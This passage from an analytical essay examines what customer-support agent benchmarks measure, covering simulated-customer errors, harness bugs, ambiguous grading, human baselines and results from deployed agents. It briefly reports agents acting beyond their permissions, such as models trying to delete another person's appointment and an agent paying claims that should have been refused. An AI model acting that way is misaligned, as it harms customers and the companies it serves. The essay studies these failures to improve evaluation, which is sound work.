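If the simulated Marta Lind invented an order number, a careful agent could look up the wrong order and fail. Li and colleagues checked how often simulated customers make such errors in Thinkingbox-bench. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 separately label 19,390 customer replies from conversations with 15 models. A reply counted as "ungrounded" if it contradicted the available facts or made an unsupported claim that could affect what the agent should do next. When the two judges disagreed, they debated the case for up to five rounds.

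The judges flagged 1,227 replies, or 6.33%. Two people independently reviewed 60 flagged replies and 60 cleared ones. One person confirmed 32 of the 60 flags and the other confirmed 30, and both agreed with all 60 clearances. If about half of all the flags are right, the customer gets something wrong in roughly 3% of its replies. The method also misses some errors, because a fact the customer invented counts as grounded when the customer repeats it later.

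How often the judges flagged the simulated customer's replies depended heavily on the agent. They flagged 0.39% of replies in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.88% in those with GPT-5.2, although the same model played the customer with the same general instructions. The agents' questions may explain the difference, because a customer that is repeatedly asked for details it doesn't have gets more opportunities to invent them. Conversations with GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 account for half the flags. The human reviewers did not check enough replies to confirm the rate for any one agent, so the true rate for GPT-5.2 could be much lower.

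Errors by the simulated customer can't explain most failures on Thinkingbox-bench. Of the 15,000 conversations in the sample, 895 (about 6%) contained a flagged reply, but each of the 15 models failed at least a third of its runs. These errors could still matter for GPT-5.2, or when comparing two models with similar scores. Li and colleagues don't report how often the runs with flagged replies failed.

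In J-tau, the simulated customer sometimes caused more failures than the agent. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the cause of each failed run. Of GLM-5.2's 63 retail failures, it attributed 36 to the customer, 23 to the agent and four to the test. For a large Qwen model on the same tasks, it attributed 16 of 51 failures to the customer. The team's explanation is that the simulated customer follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English. The exact counts are uncertain because they come from a single LLM judge.

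Simulated users seem to make fewer mistakes when their role is narrower. In MultiVerse, the simulated user can supply only the facts written for the task, usually just one, and declines to answer anything else. Human reviewers found no violations of its instructions in 97 of 100 conversations. In one of the other three, it approved a second message when its goal called for only one.

In the MultiVerse tasks that require a missing fact from the user, 29.5% of runs ended without any reply from the simulated user. Most of these were probably the agent's fault and not the simulator's. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 of them with the help of AI and found that in 99 the agent had never asked a real question. Only 4.7% of the runs without a reply passed, compared with 50.5% of those with one. The few that passed usually did so because the agent's default choice happened to match the expected answer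 or because the records contained a hint. Such lucky guesses are false passes if the test is meant to measure whether an agent asks for what it needs.

These audits test whether a simulated customer follows its script. None of them compares simulated customers with real ones, and a script can be unrealistic even when the simulated customer follows it perfectly.

### Software that holds the model back

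A harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools, limits and stopping rules. Yang and colleagues tested 12 models on the same tasks in five harnesses. One was a simple loop, and the other four were OpenHands, OpenClaw, Hermes and OpenCode, products that people use to run agents on real work. On average, the four products scored only 0.05 percentage points below the simple loop.

Some models were affected much more than that average suggests. On the tasks that require a missing fact, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both effects appeared in all three rounds of testing. The overall ranking was much steadier, with no model moving more than two places when the team switched from the simple loop to another harness. A single harness may therefore be good enough for a rough ranking, but a particular model's score could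 be off by ten points.

Some failures came from bugs. OpenCode inserted the real date into its prompt, although each task takes place on a simulated date. GPT-6 Astra used the real date and took actions on the wrong days. Anyone who saw only those actions could conclude that the model loses track of time. Hermes gave models instructions saying they could write code and run commands. Some of them then called a terminal that didn't exist, and the failed call ended the run. Hermes also dropped an identifier that Gemini 3 models need, so they sometimes returned empty responses. The team fixed these bugs before the runs it reported.

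A prompt can also lead a model to behave wrongly even when the software has no bug. OpenClaw's instructions encourage the agent to "come back with answers, not questions". In one task under OpenClaw, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls searching the services for a fact that only the user knew. In the simple loop, it asked the user and got the answer.

Yano and colleagues found a similar problem with an instruction in the original tau-bench prompt to write output as JSON, a data format for programs. In Japanese, some models also wrote their messages to the customer as JSON, and those runs failed. One of these models, Kimi-K3, passed 84.2% of runs in English and 47.5% in Japanese on the retail tasks that needed no repair. The language may explain some of the gap, but the team thinks these models' Japanese scores are too low and plans to remove the instruction.

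Thinkingbox-bench has less obvious limitations. Li and colleagues ran most models at medium reasoning effort and limited each response to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words). Private reasoning usually counts towards such a limit, so a model that reasons for too long may have no room left for its tool call. Li and colleagues don't report how often their models reached the limit. In MultiVerse, the limit was at least 32,000 tokens in nearly every configuration, and the team found no responses cut off at that length. The medium effort setting may also have lowered some models' scores, since more effort raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Corecraft.

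### The tasks GPT-6 Astra never passes

Repeated runs reduce the role of chance, but they can't reveal a fault that affects every run. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 of Thinkingbox-bench's 507 tasks in all 20 runs. The model may lack an ability that those tasks require, or there may be a fault in the golden state, policy document or output limit, which were the same in every run.

Few of the 147 tasks can be impossible. Kimi-K3 never passed 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 116 of Astra's 147 tasks one or more times. Even if the other 31 were all impossible, leaving them out would raise Astra's pass rate only from 58.3% to 62.1%.

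A disputed golden state is harder to rule out, because another model can pass such a task by luck. Suppose a task doesn't specify which of two cards should receive a refund, and the golden state has the refund on the second. An agent that always picks the first card fails all 20 runs, while an agent that picks at random passes about ten, even though their choices are equally reasonable. Astra is much more consistent than Kimi-K3, so it is more likely to fail an ambiguous task every time or pass it every time.

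Li and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous tasks when they checked the benchmark by hand. They did not treat a model's failure as evidence of a faulty task, which is sensible, because otherwise they would have removed the hardest valid tasks too. But they do not estimate how many ambiguous tasks remain.

To tell whether the agent or the test caused a failure, a tester could first compare the records that Astra left in its 20 runs of a task. If they are wrong in a different way each time, Astra probably has no reliable method for the task. If they are the same each time, the tester can check them against the policy. An agent that grants a third payment arrangement in every run, when the policy allows two, is consistently breaking the policy. But if the agent always refunds a card that the policy permits and still fails, the golden state is too narrow.

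Some policies will be too unclear for the tester to decide what they require. Several people who haven't seen the golden state could then do the task with the same records and rules. If they reach different outcomes, the agent's failure shows little about its ability. Agreement among models is a poorer guide because models often make the same mistake. In CRM-Agent-Bench, for example, 13 of 16 models tried to remove another person's appointment from the schedule.

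The settings on Thinkingbox-bench may also have lowered Astra's scores. In MultiVerse, with high reasoning effort and room for much longer responses, Astra had the best average of the 12 models, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4. On Thinkingbox-bench, both older models beat it on single runs. The two tests contain different tasks, so the reversal may have nothing to do with the settings, but it is a good reason to rerun the 147 tasks with a higher response limit and more reasoning effort.

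### Checks that separate the causes

Four checks can separate most of these faults from the agent's own mistakes. Each of them misses something:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | Tasks that pass without any work | Graders that reject correct work |
| Replay a reference solution | Broken tools, missing facts, or a grader that rejects the intended answer | Graders that reject other correct answers |
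| Read the transcripts | Invented facts, unclear rules, technical faults, lucky guesses | Anything the reader misjudges |
| Use a second harness | Misleading prompts, short limits, software bugs | Faults in the task itself |

An agent that does nothing costs the least to run, and it is most useful for checking tasks where the right outcome is to leave the records alone, as when a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids. If the grader checks only the records, the idle agent passes. It would probably also pass many of EnterpriseOps-Gym's 30 impossible tasks, so a high score on those alone would be weak evidence of good judgement. Yang and colleagues ran an agent that sent one fixed reply and made no tool calls, and it passed none of their public tasks.

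They also replayed a reference solution for every task and confirmed that it passed all the graders, which shows that each task has at least one answer the graders accept. The replay would not have exposed the "7:30" check if the reference solution also wrote the time that way. Finding that kind of fault requires correct solutions that differ from the reference, and runs by several different models are a convenient source.

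Reading transcripts takes far more work. For MultiVerse, a team of about 60 people compared several runs of each task and decided whether the model, the task, a tool or the simulated user had caused each failure. The researchers left out about 200 of the 1,000 tasks the writers delivered because the reviewers had not fully checked them or had found new problems. A test without this kind of review could easily contain many unnoticed faulty tasks.

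Testing a model in a second harness is useful only if the runs are repeated. When Yang and colleagues moved a model from the simple loop to another harness, the result on a given task changed 24.7% of the time. But it also changed 21.7% of the time when they reran the same model in the same harness. If a task fails in one harness and passes in another, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

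For Astra, a tester would need to examine only 147 tasks. A capability gap would be the best remaining explanation for a failure if Astra still failed the task in every run with a second harness, a higher output limit and more reasoning, and if people working from the same policy agreed with the golden state.

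## What a pass rate says about real customer-support work

Even if an agent caused all of its failures, its pass rate only describes how it did on a set of test tasks, and most readers want to know how well it would do a job. The headline of a PYMNTS news article, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), presents a test result as a finding about jobs. The article covers a test by UC Berkeley researchers, who collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of them.

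The headline leaves out how the researchers chose and graded the assignments, although the article explains both. The assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufactured part, would normally take a person hours to weeks, while most jobs also include many shorter tasks. An agent failed an assignment if one item was missing or incorrect, so a nearly finished filing received no credit. Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, said they built the test to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Long, hard assignments suit that purpose, but they are poor for estimating how much ordinary work agents can do.

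Similarly, Corecraft's top score means that agents can do about 30% of a support worker's job only if the test has the same mix of tasks as the job, people would pass nearly all of them, and a failed run is as serious as a badly handled case.

### The mix of tasks

Suppose a share wᵢ of a company's requests is of type i, and an agent handles that type correctly with probability pᵢ. The share of all requests it handles correctly is

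w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A benchmark score is the same sum with the benchmark's own shares. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| | Agent's success rate | Share of the test | Share of the company's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 95% | 10% | 80% |
| Difficult requests | 25% | 90% | 20% |
| Agent's overall result | | 32% | 81% |

The same agent passes 32% of the test and handles 81% of the company's requests correctly, but those requests can make up a smaller share of the work. If a routine request takes an employee five minutes and a difficult one takes 30, the requests the agent handles correctly account for only 53% of the employee's time.

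Corecraft probably has a larger share of difficult tasks than a real help desk. Mehta and colleagues write that everything in the environment exists to support "diverse, challenging tasks". They also say the tasks mirror real professional work, but that doesn't mean such tasks are common.

Thinkingbox-bench includes routine requests, such as one about a delayed parcel, and unusual ones, such as one for emergency access to a bank's live systems. Li and colleagues don't claim that the mix is representative. Each of the five domains has about 100 tasks. Across 14 models, the average pass rate was 58.81% in retail and 33.18% in car insurance, so a test with a larger share of retail tasks would have produced higher average scores. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues found that every model did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

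There is little published evidence on the mix of easy and difficult requests in real customer support. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes many requests as straightforward and "a meaningful share" as difficult, for example because the customer has several connected goals or the agent has to change records. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, from the communications company Dialpad, comes closer to ordinary work by using recurring workflows extracted from real support transcripts. To predict an agent's results at a company, a tester would also have to weight each workflow by how often it occurs there.

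Real work can also be harder than the tests. The simulated customers in Thinkingbox-bench are always cooperative, and the benchmark leaves out cases with more than one acceptable outcome. We therefore can't conclude that agents would do better in a real job just because the benchmark's mix of tasks is difficult.

### How people do on these tests

Mehta and colleagues give no human score for Corecraft. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* mentions gaps that remain before "human-level task completion", but it ranks only AI models. Experienced support workers would probably notice some of the things the agents missed, such as a search that returns exactly ten orders. They might still miss a requirement occasionally, and under strict grading they would fail the task if they missed even one.

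Some tests of other kinds of office work do include people:

| Test | Who took part | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena++ | 15 people, on 98 tasks | 93.9% | 2.1% (GPT-4o) |
| SlackBench | 3 researchers, with AI tools | 84.5% | – |
| LiveAgentBench | – | 69.25% | 23.85% (agents) |

The tasks in *WorkArena++* (2024) involve ServiceNow's business software. Most of the human participants had little or no experience with it and got only 15 minutes of video instruction and 15 minutes to explore. Their 93.9% pass rate is strong evidence that GPT-4o, now an old model, did not fail because the tasks were impossible.

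*SlackBench* (2026) tests work on shared software projects. Its three participants could use assistants such as Claude Code but still failed about one task in six. Their scores on the four types of task ranged from 75% to 91%. In *LiveAgentBench* (2026), which covers a broad range of everyday and professional tasks, people failed almost a third of the tasks.

These results make it risky to assume that support workers would score near 100% on Corecraft, though they don't show what workers would score. An agent that passes 30.8% of the tasks would succeed about half as often as workers if they passed 60%, and about a third as often if they passed 95%.

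Some tests compare agents with a reference solution instead of a human score. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the job of an engineer who builds AI systems for a customer. The agent has to question the customer's staff, find rules that nobody mentioned, and deliver a working system. A score of 0 means the customer's results haven't changed, and 1 means they have improved as much as they would with a solution written by experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.56.

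Every reference solution in FDE-Gym scores at least 0.95 under the same grader, so a good solution exists for each task. But the experts who wrote these solutions also designed the tasks, so they knew the hidden rules and could revise their work. An engineer who started with only the customer's request might miss some of those rules. Yang and colleagues are still collecting results from industry experts who work under the same conditions as the agents.

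A human baseline for Corecraft would need several support workers to attempt the same tasks with the same records, tools and grading. They should have time to learn the company's systems first, since employees normally do.

### Results from deployed agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Their most quoted finding is that 68% of deployed agents take ten or fewer steps before a person intervenes. Only 86 of the 306 responses concerned agents in production or a pilot, and the question about steps received 60 answers, so 68% is about 41 systems. They come from many industries, and about half of the deployed systems serve a company's own employees.

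*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* presents this finding as a sign that current agents have real limits. This has some support, since reliability was the main challenge for the teams Pan and colleagues studied. But the teams also chose short runs to keep control and get faster responses. An agent limited to ten steps could still finish many support requests, because the average Thinkingbox-bench task takes between four and nine actions.

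For results from live customer support, the most detailed source is Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared five new agents with earlier systems by assigning customers to one or the other. They measured two outcomes. The self-service rate is the share of cases that customers complete without a human employee. The satisfaction score comes from a survey after the conversation, and equals the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. The table gives the differences in percentage points:

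| Agent's work | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Change in self-service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Product questions | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |

Customers were happier with each of the five agents than with the system it replaced, and four of the agents scored within about ten points of human experts. The comparison with people is imperfect because an agent passes a case to an employee when it lacks the necessary data or has low confidence in its answer, so employees probably receive harder cases. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by transferring frustrated customers. A high rating also doesn't prove that the records are right, since Marta Lind might give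 one to an agent that has just sent her refund to the wrong card.

Two other studies had reviewers check conversations with deployed agents. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), reviewers judged a new customer-service system accurate in 89.52% of sampled sessions, compared with 79.00% for the system it replaced. The new system draws on a collection of frequently asked questions and follows a fixed workflow, so much of its work is probably easier than changing records while following a long policy.

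*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support-chat agent. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of its conversations, compared with 25.9% in a control group. In a separate check of 722 conversation segments, 0.7% contained a critical error. After the launch, the agent's average daily automation rate was between 84% and 88%.

These agents do useful work, but none of the figures is a strict pass rate. An agent can have a self-service rate of 80% and still leave unnoticed mistakes in the records.

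### Whether test scores predict live results

No published study appears to have compared scores on Corecraft, Thinkingbox-bench, EnterpriseOps-Gym or the tau-bench family with the results of live support agents. Few companies would have the data for such a comparison. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 used no benchmark and relied on methods such as live trials and user feedback.

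Nubank has compared results from its own tests with customer satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues plotted both measures for successive versions of the card-delivery agent, and versions that failed fewer checks generally had happier customers. The two versions that improved most in testing, by about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, while one that barely improved in testing had almost no gain in satisfaction.

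In a later study, *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade real and simulated conversations with four versions of the same agent. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74. The same versions came first and last in both sets, but the order of the middle two differed. With only four versions, unrelated scores would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The comparison also doesn't cover what happened to the customers afterwards. Real customers wrote no more than 50 words in 89% of conversations, while simulated customers were that brief in only 22%.

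Alcobaça and colleagues also used simulation to choose a new model for Nubank's card-management agent. They tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked a version of Qwen3.5. It did better than the current model on some checks, but it failed 35.2% of the time when looking up information, compared with 2.4% for the current one. The team revised the new model's instructions to fix this before testing it with real customers. In that live test, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 points and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

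A company can evidently use its own tests to find promising agents and fix them before customers use them. The study supports public benchmarks less strongly, because Nubank built its tests around its own procedures and customers. The simulated tools also returned made-up results instead of changing real records, so the study doesn't show whether a comparison with a golden state predicts live outcomes.

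### What a failed run costs

Every failed run counts the same in a benchmark, but the harm to a company depends on what the agent did wrong, whether anyone caught the mistake in time, and whether it can be undone.

Some failures are worse than doing nothing. Mistral Small 4 built systems that left the customer worse off in 51 of FDE-Gym's 95 tasks, for example by paying claims that the company should have refused. The three leading models did so in only one to four tasks.

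Other failures do little harm because the agent hands the case to a person. *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents in live use, treats an appropriate handoff as a correct outcome. In a test with a golden state, an agent that passed Marta's case to an employee would fail if the expected records contained a completed return, even though at a real shop she would just get her refund a little later.

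*Act or Escalate?* (2026) examines this choice as a comparison of costs. If p is the chance that the agent is right, W is the cost of a wrong action and L is the labour cost of a handoff, acting is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × W < L

If a handoff costs the shop $5 and a wrong refund costs $50, the agent should act alone only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. If the mistake would cost $500, the threshold rises to 99%. The study found that language models judge their own accuracy poorly and differ widely in when they escalate. So a company can't safely rely on the agent's confidence alone, and may need fixed rules for the most expensive actions.

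Many companies require a human to check some of an AI support agent's actions. G2's *We put 10 AI support agents to work at the same company* (2026) includes interviews with more than 20 buyers of support agents, who described human checks on refunds, payments and account changes. An executive at a Canadian financial company said the agent handles questions alone, but "everything transactional needs a human validating before action".

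These checks reduce the harm from mistakes, but they also take time. Suppose a shop has 1,000 returns to process, and an employee working alone would need six minutes for each, or 100 hours in total. Instead, an agent prepares each return and the employee spends two minutes checking it. The employee catches 80% of the agent's mistakes and redoes those cases:

| | Agent wrong in 10% of cases | Agent wrong in 70% of cases |
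|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 80 | 560 |
| Mistakes missed | 20 | 140 |
| Employee's time | 41 hours | 89 hours |

The more accurate agent saves 59 hours, and 20 of its mistakes get through. An agent that is wrong in 70% of cases, about as often as the best agents fail Corecraft tasks, saves only 11 hours, and 140 of its mistakes get through. A low pass rate on a company's own requests would therefore matter even if a person checked every action.

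*HAS-Bench* (2026) measures part of this effect with a "rescue rate", the share of tasks that an agent fails alone but completes when a simulated person takes part. GPT-4.1 plays that person, so the rate can't show how often a busy employee would notice a mistake.

Software can also prevent some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues require that repeating an action has no further effect, which could prevent a double payment like the $15.50 checkout in CRM-Agent-Bench. They first release each new version to between 1% and 5% of customers. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read records but not change them. None of these measures makes the model more capable, and some mistakes can't be undone. An employee can correct a ticket's status or cancel a return, but can't take back a customer's address once the agent has disclosed it to someone else.

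### The makers' interests

Most of these tests come from companies with products to sell. Surge AI sells training environments, so low scores on Corecraft help it promote them. After describing the agents' failures, Mehta and colleagues call the missing skills "precisely the types of skills that benefit from RL [reinforcement learning] training".

Sierra, Salesforce and Microsoft sell agents, and a high score on their tests can make the technology look ready to buy. A low score can also help them if customers conclude that a model needs the software a vendor builds around it.

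G2 runs a marketplace for business software, earns money from vendors, and benefits if buyers trust its evaluations. It tested ten vendors' products in a simulated company and reported accuracy of 73% to 97% and policy compliance of 60% to 95%. These scores are much higher than Corecraft's, but G2 measured each quality separately instead of requiring a run to meet every criterion. Its policy was also one page long, while the longest in Thinkingbox-bench has nearly 3,700 words.

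A commercial interest doesn't make a result wrong, particularly when outsiders can check it. Microsoft has published the code and tasks for Thinkingbox-bench, so other researchers can rerun the models and inspect the golden states, but they can't do the same for Nubank's customer conversations.

Reports on live agents also have a selection problem. Companies have more reason to publish successful deployments than abandoned ones, and Pan and colleagues limited their main analysis to agents that had reached at least a pilot. The published results are therefore probably better than those of a typical attempt to use an agent.
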